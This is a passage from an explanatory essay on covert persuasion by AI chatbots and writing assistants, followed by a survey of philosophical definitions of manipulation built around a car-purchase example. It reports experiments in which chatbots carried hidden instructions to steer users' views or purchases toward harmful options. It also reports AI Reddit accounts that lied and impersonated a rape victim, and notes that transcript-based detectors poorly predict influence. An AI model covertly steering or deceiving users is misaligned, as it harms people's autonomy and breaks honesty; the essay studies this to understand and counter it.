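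The experiment tested the tags, explanations and notices together, so it cannot show which of them people needed. It measured beliefs only before and after the conversation, so it cannot show whether DISARM prevented people's beliefs from shifting or reversed a shift after the first three replies. This would matter a lot for Ana, because a warning at the finance stage would come after she had accepted a car for £13,481.

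### What disclosure cannot do

A warning can weaken a true message as well as a misleading one. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was instructed to persuade them of the view of most academic economists while remaining truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. This reduced persuasion by 28%. The share who gave up their misconception completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

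These participants wrote more and argued more, apparently to defend their side. The result limits what a judge can conclude from the other experiments. If Ana would have refused the car after hearing about the commission, the secret affected her decision, but the salesman's advice may still have been good and his reasons true. She might have turned down a car that suited her. Orchinik and Rand likewise say that future work should look for warnings that make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. Their own lesson did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but they did not test it on a chatbot giving helpful advice.

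Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. For example, once the salesman has told Ana about his commission, turning down his suggestion could feel like accusing him of greed.

A disclosure's accuracy depends on who writes it. The researchers in these experiments knew the persuader's instructions and reported them accurately. A company describing its own chatbot may leave out the awkward parts, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. They also expect people to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. None of the experiments could test that, because each took place in a single session, whereas hidden persuasion can go on for weeks. Most also required people to talk to the chatbot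 for a minimum number of messages, so they provide little evidence about whether a warning would make someone leave the chat.

None of these experiments tested a warning about where a series of small suggestions would lead. The most detailed disclosures told people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them, which position it favoured and what methods it would use. But someone who knows that a salesman wants to sell her a more expensive car may still judge each suggestion against the last one, as Ana did in version (a), where she knew about the commission from the start. To address this, a disclosure would have to tell her how many suggestions were coming and what they would add up to, for example "I'm going to recommend five changes, and together they'll more than double the price."

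## Measuring hidden influence by chatbots and writing tools

The chatbots in the disclosure experiments were sure of an audience, because the researchers paid people to talk to them. At home, the same people might ask a chatbot about a rash, a recipe and a spreadsheet, and never give it an opening to argue about tax policy. So there are two things to measure:

average effect on users = share who receive the argument × average effect on those who receive it

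A survey experiment fixes the share at close to 100% and measures only the second term. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such experiments with 19 AI models on more than 700 political issues. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) puts the average shift in those experiments at around 10 points out of 100.

To measure both terms, researchers have to let people use a chatbot more or less as they please, give a random part of the group a version with a hidden instruction, and compare the two groups' views some weeks later. They also have to ask people what they noticed, because some may have seen the influence even though nobody announced it.

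### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a test of this kind. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks everyone simply got used to the service, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

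- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against the user's earlier view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction for eight weeks. In the final survey, a separate chatbot then argued against the person's view on basic income.

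Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to explain basic income and add one or two sentences for or against it when a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening arose. A second AI model looked for insertions that seemed forced, and the software cut those that came in the last paragraph of a reply. Users earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any topic.

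Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic on which hidden persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into ordinary talk about work and money. Even so, the hidden instruction had very little effect.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
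| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.034 estimate runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The seven weekly surveys during the study showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

Velez and colleagues use "overt" to describe a conversation that was plainly an argument about basic income, which does not mean that the persuader declared an aim. The two treatments also differed in how long the argument was and how soon afterwards the researchers measured its effect. The tenfold gap therefore does not show that keeping an aim secret makes persuasion weaker.

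### Why the effect was so small

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the hidden-persuasion group.

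The chatbot did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned basic income. It argued for the policy more readily than against it, and its objections often began by granting the policy's benefits. The researchers therefore also measured the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot did argue its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. If the instruction influenced only those people, the average effect came from about half the group, and the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.067 SD. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD. It would be slightly too high if the weaker mentions also influenced some people.

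This makes it possible to separate the two terms. If the chatbot had moved those 51% as far as the overt conversation moved people, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The shortage of openings therefore accounts for the drop from 0.36 to about 0.18, and something else has to explain the proportionally larger drop from 0.18 to 0.034.

The most likely explanation is that the arguments were so short. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Timing probably matters too, because the overt group answered the questions right after their conversation. In the hidden-persuasion experiment, the effect was 0.099 SD among people whose chats gave an opening to raise the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those whose chats gave one in the seven days before it. The effect seems to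 fade, but people chose their own topics, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Users' views moved no further in the group that received more mentions. That group, the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings, later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But the difference between one brief mention and two is slight, so this result is little evidence about the effect of twenty.

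In a side test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some users, it had a secret instruction to stress social media's benefits for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect on basic income. This shift in attitudes shrank to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after about nine. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, but it still suggests that a hidden instruction can work reasonably well once the user has a reason to talk about the subject.

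### What the users noticed

People in the hidden-persuasion group felt slightly more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 SD, or about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They also found it slightly more biased. After the overt conversation, the feeling of being persuaded was 1.55 SD higher than after a chat on a neutral topic.

The hidden instruction also made users less willing to recommend the service or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. They sent about as many messages as the other users and trusted the service as much. Velez and colleagues added these questions late and treat the answers as exploratory.

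A small average difference like this could mean that a few people saw exactly what was going on, or that many had a faint suspicion. Participants were not asked which topic the chatbot was pushing, so there is no way to tell whether the people who were persuaded were the ones who noticed nothing. They had also all read at sign-up that they might see persuasive material, a notice that ordinary customers don't get.

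Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a bigger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, and that users would then be more likely to notice and leave. To provide some indirect support, they took messages that users had sent to the hidden persuader, generated new replies under an overt instruction, and had an automatic model of user preferences score both sets of replies. The hidden persuader's replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

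Some features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be in everyday life. People are easily swayed on the topic it used, and the payments and suggested topics created extra opportunities to persuade. Other features probably made it harder. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade or give it slanted sources. Four weeks is also a short time to come to rely on an assistant.

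For judging a case like Ana's, the choice of outcome matters more than any of these. The experiment measured attitudes to a policy that no participant could adopt or reject alone, so nobody had an intention about basic income that the chatbot could leave intact while changing the details. Openings are also scarce only for topics the user does not raise. For example, someone who asks an assistant which car to buy has already given it an opening.

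### When people ask for advice

Hidden steering seems to work much better when people have asked for advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Some decisions were purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each came with four options, one good and three harmful. In the purchases, one harmful option exceeded the stated budget and had features the buyer had not asked for, which is close to what happened to Ana.

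Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. A second, manipulative version had a hidden target: its instructions offered 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others, and none for the good one. A third version had the same target plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three versions could see the user's personality scores.

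| Switched to a harmful option | Helpful chatbot | Hidden target | Hidden target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The purchase figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful chatbot and 62.3% for the one with a hidden target, which would narrow the gap from 33 percentage points to about 27, still a large difference. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people switched, so a chatbot evidently does not need one to steer people.

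Sabour and colleagues think that most participants were unaware of the manipulation, because large majorities called the manipulative chatbots helpful. That is weak evidence, since a customer can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he wants to make a sale. The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned them anyway. In the purchasing decisions, 13.2% of people with the plain manipulative chatbot did so, compared with 28.9% of those whose chatbot used the tactics. For the emotional decisions, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. These are minimum figures, because people often don't mention what they notice. They are also imprecise, because each group had only roughly 39 people.

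The participants were acting out someone else's problem with someone else's budget, and had nothing to lose by choosing badly. The bookshop experiment is a useful check on whether these low stakes mattered, because its customers expected to receive the book they chose, and a chatbot with a hidden sales instruction still moved their choices by about 34 percentage points. In both experiments, the chatbot steered the choice people had come to make.

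### Writing tools

A writing assistant can influence people without a conversation. It suggests the next few words as a person types, and the person accepts or ignores them. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

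Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, who wrote about disputed public questions such as the death penalty. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, and most did not realise that it was biased or that it had influenced them. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

Warnings worked less well here than in the chatbot experiments, where four sentences about a chatbot's possible motives roughly halved its influence. Writers may find it harder than readers do to discount a suggested argument as somebody else's, because they have accepted it into their own text. The Swedish voters who defended a doctored survey form were in a similar position. This explanation is a guess, and the tasks differ in other ways. Like most of the chatbot studies, these experiments measured opinions just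 after the task, so they do not show how long the change lasts.

### What a transcript cannot tell

Checking a chatbot's conversations for manipulation would be much cheaper than running an experiment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim that could harm the user, such as encouraging risky investments, and in others it had one meant to do good. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

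The ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, but this figure ignores direction. Someone who goes from 50 to 60 and someone who goes from 50 to 40 both count as having moved 10 points. Some movement is also likely without any influence, because few people put a slider back in exactly the same place. Taking direction into account, the typical change was close to zero. Showing that the hidden aims mattered would require comparing these conditions with the ones that had no hidden aim, but the paper's main analysis addresses a different question.

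Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language, which together gave each conversation nine scores. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, was reliably related to how far people's beliefs moved, and its correlation of 0.137 accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their predictions were still off by 14 to 17 points on average.

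Transcripts are good evidence of attempts to steer users. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same questions every month and look for changes in its answers. Such an audit could show that a company had begun to steer its users, but not whether the users went along. Similarly, a recording from the showroom can't prove whether Ana would have bought the car anyway, however much or little pressure it contains.

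### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measured opinions, not actions like Ana's signing of a contract. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants, treats changes in behaviour and changes in belief as separate questions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to separate them. It reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI models tried to persuade them to do things such as sign a real petition or give money to charity. Conversations with the AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour went together.

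If that is right, a shift in opinion, whether as small as the 0.034 SD on basic income or much larger, is a poor guide to what the same chatbot could get people to do. Signing a petition takes a few seconds, and people may do it because somebody asked nicely, without changing their minds. Buying a car is a much bigger step, and none of these results shows that a chatbot could get someone to do it.

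### Do laboratory results carry over?

Researchers disagree about how much the laboratory results matter outside the laboratory. Simon argues that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is hard. Experiments pay participants for that attention. He cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, against $100 for traditional campaigning, a modest saving. Figures from Anthropic, which Velez and colleagues quote, also suggest that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade voters. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

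Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides the best laboratory evidence. In it, AI models changed people's minds more effectively than professional canvassers and expert debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Linch objects that the donations were fractions of a pound. When the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to messages as long as theirs, the two were about equally persuasive.

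Other evidence, some of it from the same article, points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. By Linch's account, the AI was more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users, and did better than the same model had in a laboratory comparison. It also lied freely, and in one case posed as a victim of rape. Few ethics committees would approve that, so laboratory studies may understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. They may also miss influence that builds slowly through attachment to an AI, which a sentence or two about basic income does not draw on. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-running studies in which people sought more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

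The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mostly have different uses of AI in mind. The field experiment is the best evidence about a general assistant that tries to slip in a topic its users have not raised, and the sceptics seem right about that case. It is much weaker evidence about a shopping assistant, a financial adviser or a companion, where the user brings the topic, talks about it at length and may act on the advice the same day. The Reddit accounts did so well partly because the people they wrote to had asked for an argument. For assistants that advise on a topic the user brings, laboratory results are probably a fair guide to whether steering can work, but a less reliable guide to how large the effect would be with real money at stake.

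None of these experiments tests Ana's problem directly. A direct test would recruit people who were about to buy something and have them write down what they wanted and the most they would pay. Researchers would randomly assign a third of them to a neutral assistant, a third to one that raised the price a little at each step, and a third to one that recommended the expensive product straight away. They would then compare what people bought with what they had written. Before showing people their notes, the researchers would ask them to recall their original limit. Someone who named a higher figure would have missed both the change and the influence behind it.

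### Questions to ask of a study

- **Outcome.** Did the researchers measure an opinion, a hypothetical choice or something people really did? If nobody had a plan at the start, the study can't show that the AI changed one.
- **Dose.** How many people received the argument, how long was it, and who raised the subject? An average over everyone in the group, like the 0.034, is not comparable with an average over people who all had the conversation.
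- **Awareness.** Did people have to volunteer a suspicion, rate a general feeling of bias, or say which way the AI was pushing them? Volunteered suspicions give the lowest figures. A general rating may pick up vague unease that would not have helped anyone to resist.
- **Comparison group.** What did the other participants use? Velez and colleagues compared their one-sided account of social media with a balanced one, and their argument about basic income with no argument at all. A simple before-and-after comparison counts every change of mind as the AI's work.
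- **Duration.** How long did the influence last, and how long afterwards did anyone check? Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the last one, but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows whether the much larger effect of the overt conversation lasted either.

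## Testing the influence against definitions of manipulation

After tracing the steps and finding out what the salesman hid, a judge can ask whether the salesman manipulated Ana. Philosophers have proposed many definitions of manipulation, and the four versions of her purchase are useful for comparing them.

Several definitions depend on why the salesman discussed one detail at a time, which the description of version (a) leaves out. That may be how people usually talk about cars, or he may have wanted to keep Ana from thinking about her £8,000 limit. Version (c) is the same as (a) until the lie about the lender, so the verdicts on (c) below concern only that lie.

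### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning the listener is not aware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Alan Ware's older definition (1981) is looser, because it is enough that the listener does not understand how the influence works.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits the popular image of the manipulator as a puppeteer. It also solves what Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, calls the demarcation dilemma. Suppose a man sees exactly how a friend is influencing him and does what the friend wants. If he does it willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with the influence. If he does it unwillingly, the friend seems to have coerced him. That leaves no separate category for manipulation unless it is influence people don't see.

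Klenk still rejects the definition, because some manipulation is open. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, a city her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man is competing for promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the job.

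Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence, rather than on what the influencer does. If a car salesman tells two buyers to imagine their colleagues' faces when they see the car, and only one spots the appeal to pride, then by this definition he has manipulated only the other, although he treated both the same way. This objection is weaker than the examples, because "persuade" also applies only when the attempt succeeds, and nobody finds that odd. We can say that the salesman *acted manipulatively* towards both buyers and *manipulated* one of them. But that distinction doesn't answer the example of Janice, because her father succeeded in manipulating her openly.

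Version (b) fits the definition only if Ana could not easily have found out about the commission, so it does not fit if the salesman would have told her as soon as she asked. The lie in (c) might not fit either, since a phone call to the lender might have exposed it. This is a problem for the definition, because Susser and colleagues treat deception as manipulation, and being easy to check does not make a lie more honest. Versions (a) and (d) do not fit, because Ana could see how far she had gone just by remembering £8,000. Ware's looser definition might include (a), as Ana may not have understood why the increases seemed so acceptable. But people often misjudge why they agreed to something, so that definition would make much honest persuasion manipulation too.

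### Hidden aims

Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that manipulation requires the persuader's aim to be hidden, because people who know they are receiving advice but mistake its purpose have less reason to resist it. Othello, for example, knows that Iago is influencing him but takes him for a friend.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone can be manipulative even though the aim is obvious. Gregory Whitfield (2020) requires only that the persuader be able to deny the aim. The encyclopedia doubts that this answers the objection, since nagging works just as well when the nagger could not deny the aim.

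Under the second part of Whitfield's definition, the persuader must be trying to get the other person to want or do something other than what the persuader thinks they already want. So whether the salesman manipulated Ana depends partly on whether he knew about the £8,000. If she never mentioned a figure, he may have thought she was happy to spend £19,000.

Version (b) is the clearest case of a hidden aim, if he did know. Versions (a) and (d) don't meet the definition, although (d) would if he had invented the missed lunch break. In (c) he openly wants to sell the warranty, but he pretends to be passing on a lender's rule. Belohrad could say that this is a false aim. But every liar pretends to be informing people, so the definition would then cover all lies.

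### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating three levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting, and to act manipulatively is to try to move it further from that setting:

- **Belief:** A person's beliefs should be true, and the person should attend to all and only those that are relevant to the matter at hand.
- **Desire:** The person's strongest desire should be for what they believe there is most reason to do.
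- **Emotion:** The person's emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

This explains why the same method can be manipulation on one occasion and not on another. Someone who vividly describes starving children to make a listener as sad as the facts warrant is not manipulating anyone. The definition includes some omissions, such as when charity collectors do not mention that most of the money goes on salaries and other overheads. It also includes some open tactics. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn because he wants Chinese food. He is trying to make his preference count for more than it should, though he is not misinforming Gretel, who already knew what he wanted.

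Claudia Mills (1995) gives a narrower definition, in which a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Barnhill's (2014) definition is close to Noggle's but adds that the resulting belief, desire or emotion is typically or probably not in the person's own interest.

All of this depends on whose standards decide what counts as faulty, and Noggle thinks they should be the influencer's. People who say what they believe is false are lying even if it turns out to be true, and he wants manipulation to work the same way. He also thinks a rule against manipulation would be pointless if people could not tell when they were breaking it. His view has the uncomfortable consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, and neither is an advertiser who believes every silly suggestion in the advertisement. Gillian Brock put the advertiser case to Noggle as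 a counterexample. He replies that someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying either, and that we can criticise such people for other faults.

Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein prefer an objective standard, while Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent. To apply an objective standard, a judge must decide how much Ana ought to care about automatic braking. To apply Noggle's, the judge must find out what the salesman thought she ought to care about, and Noggle admits that one can seldom be sure of this with a stranger. He therefore suggests that people examine their own motives instead of relying on blame and punishment. Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that even the influencer's standard may be unclear. In Ana's case, it could mean what the salesman would want in her place, or what he thinks would serve the goals she came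 in with.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives counterexamples in which the manipulator is not trying to cause a faulty state of mind. In one, a politician who does not care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk considers the reply that the voters did go wrong, because they acted on an insincere influence. But then manipulating people would mean getting them to break a rule against being manipulated, which is close to circular. The example will not persuade everyone, since a barrister may also give good arguments for a conclusion she does not believe, and few people would say that she manipulates the jury. In Klenk's other example, a cafeteria manager puts the salad where children will take it. He wants them to eat salad and does not care whether they reason badly when they choose it.

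On Noggle's definition, the salesman in (b) acted manipulatively, because he wanted Ana to believe he was neutral and knew he was not. So did the salesman in (d), unless he sincerely thought she owed him a sale for his lunch break. In (a), the answer depends on why he went step by step. If he thought her limit was relevant and tried to keep her mind off it, he acted manipulatively, although he said nothing false.

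The lie in (c) also fits, since Noggle counts every lie as manipulation. Todd's encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* (2013) gives a reason to doubt this. He adapts an example from Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road earns a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk, so he sends drivers there when they ask the way to Pinsk. He has deceived them, but it seems odd to say that he manipulated them. Rudinow's explanation is that the man exploits the drivers' existing goal without changing it. Todd replies that the man could change their goal by inventing an accident on the Pinsk road, and they would still feel duped rather than manipulated. Todd suspects that the trick is too crude to count as manipulation, because it relies on people's general trust rather than special knowledge of the victim. The salesman's lie about the lender would likewise work on almost any buyer. So his most obvious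 fault may just be lying, and calling it manipulation may add nothing to the criticism.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, but not overwhelmingly hard. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) draw the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to refuse.

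Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are the clearest examples of manipulation on this approach, but they are hard to explain with definitions based on secrecy. However, the approach doesn't count Iago as manipulating Othello when he misleads him without pressing him to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most of these writers say only that *some* manipulation is pressure. On that weaker claim, Iago is not a counterexample, but a lack of pressure doesn't rule out manipulation either. The approach can therefore show that the salesman in (d) manipulated Ana, but it can't settle the other three cases.

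An obvious response is to count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. Rudinow (1978) does something like this when he defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. An either-or definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why people use the same word for a guilt trip and a doctored photograph. Each of the remaining definitions offers an explanation, except Shlomo Cohen's, which treats the variety as part of the concept.

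### Carelessness and interference

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A persuader acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. the persuader aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
2. the persuader disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had shown the other person no reasons. Janice's father fits this description if he would have used any method that kept her at home. The insincere politician fits it if she used good arguments only because they won votes. Even if Ana had good reasons to buy the car, the salesman fits it too unless he cared whether his way of selling would show her those reasons.

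This definition fits people who do not fully know what they are doing. Marcia Baron (2014) argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to act and be reckless about how. Kate Manne (2014) describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty, though not consciously. A salesman who has never noticed that he nearly always recommends the more expensive car is similar.

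The definition is also very broad. It seems to include a man who wears cologne on a date, since he is hardly trying to show his date reasons for liking him. Todd thinks many people would refuse to call that manipulation, partly because everyone knows that people do such things on dates. Klenk can answer that the word, as he uses it, implies no blame. He accepts that parents often influence small children carelessly and suspects that this is often permissible. But if a judge adopts his definition, calling an act manipulation no longer accuses anyone of wrongdoing.

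Klenk's definition may also have a gap, because the second condition covers only reasons *for* doing what the persuader wants. A salesman could take great care to show Ana every real advantage of the estate car and never mention a drawback. Klenk might reply that nobody can see how strong a reason is without knowing what counts against it, but that is not part of the condition.

In all four versions, the judge has to ask how the salesman chose what to say. If he praises automatic braking because Ana drives on motorways at night, (a) is not manipulation, but it is if he praises it to everyone because it sells, even if he uses the same true words. The lie and the nagging are careless however he chose them, because neither could be meant to show Ana a real reason.

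Gorin (2018) and Massimo Renzo (2025) also focus on reasons, but they require more than indifference. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that the person either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. He stresses that manipulators rely on the person's reasoning to bring about the result they want, rather than switching it off.

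The "wrong reason" clause helps with (b). Even if the estate car was the best choice for Ana, she may have bought it because she thought a neutral adviser had recommended it, when there was no neutral adviser. The clause also covers (d) if the salesman wanted her to buy out of guilt. But there are many kinds of reasons, as the encyclopedia points out. Ana may have had good financial reasons to stop at £8,000 and good safety reasons to go further. Until Renzo's definition specifies which reasons count, two judges could both read it correctly and still reach opposite verdicts on (a).

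### Mistakes

In a later book, *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by redefining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. A trick produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement, a mistake philosophers call *akrasia*, or weakness of will. On this view the salesman in (d) manipulated Ana if she thought "I really shouldn't" and signed anyway.

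But giving in to pressure can be sensible. Klenk describes a husband, Mark, who tells his wife to eat his terrible cooking or he will hurt himself. If she believes him, eating the food may well be what she has most reason to do. She would then have made no mistake, yet this is clearly emotional blackmail. A defender of the Mistake Account could reply that she faces a real threat, which is closer to coercion. That reply is plausible for Mark but less so for milder cases, such as a parent who decides that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Noggle says it remains to be seen whether his claim about weakness of will is convincing.

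On this account, whether (d) was manipulation depends on what Ana thought as she signed. It was manipulation if she judged that spending another £3,048 was not worth it but paid because she could not face refusing again. If she decided that the warranty was fairly good value and that agreeing would also end an unpleasant afternoon, it was not manipulation, even though the salesman behaved in the same way.

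### No sharp definition

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, a chapter of his book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, thinks that all attempts at a definition have failed because manipulation is a *cluster concept*. There are ten features that count towards it, and none of them is necessary:

- the kind of aim the persuader has
- how strong that aim is
- getting into the other person's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
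- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the other person
- whether the persuader acts for his own sake
- making the other person a pawn in a larger plan
- how little influence people would normally expect in that situation

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. In a neighbouring chapter, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) adds that argument and other kinds of influence are often two aspects of the same act, so we cannot identify manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion. For example, Ana's salesman influences her through both argument and tone when he explains the braking system in a warm, confident voice.

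Version (a) is a weak case of manipulation on this view. The salesman acts for his own sake, but buyers expect plenty of persuasion in a showroom and he is open about his commission. In (b) he is less open, and people don't expect someone who seems to be a neutral adviser to be selling. In (c) he deceives Ana about her options, and in (d) he exploits her reluctance to seem ungrateful.

The list may not settle whether a case is manipulation. Cohen thinks that people recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, and two judges may look at (d) and see different things. But the list at least lets them find out which feature they disagree about. It also suits a debate that is unresolved. *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies's editorial for a debate in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, introduces articles in which Noggle and Cohen criticise each other's views. Comments from four more philosophers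 are due in March 2027.

### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | (a) Commission known | (b) Commission hidden | (c) Lie about the lender | (d) Nagging and guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if she couldn't easily find out | Yes, if she couldn't easily check | No |
| Hidden aim | No | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Trickery, by his own standard | Only if he wanted her to forget her limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless he thought she owed him |
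| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Carelessness | Only if he would have said anything that sold | Only if he would have said anything that sold | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with reasons | Only if he wanted her to ignore a good reason to stop | Yes, if he hid it to win undeserved trust | Yes | Yes, if he wanted her to buy out of guilt |
| Mistake | Only if he led her to forget her limit | Yes, if she relied on his neutrality | Yes | Only if she acted against her own judgement |
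| Cluster of features | Weak case | Stronger case | Stronger case | Stronger case |

No version gets the same answer in every row. Most of the conditions in the table concern what the salesman was thinking, so evidence such as sales training and messages to colleagues is important. The Mistake Account also requires evidence of what Ana was thinking, and the hidden-influence definition requires evidence of what she could have found out.

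### Why version (b) is so hard

Every statement in (b) is true, nobody applies pressure, and the car may be a good one. To see what the definitions disagree about, suppose three salesmen say the same words to Ana and hide the same commission.

A *cynical* salesman thinks the estate car is a poor choice for his customer. He hides his aim, gives her reasons he thinks are bad, and tries to make her choose badly. Everyone except a strict believer in the pressure view can call this manipulation.

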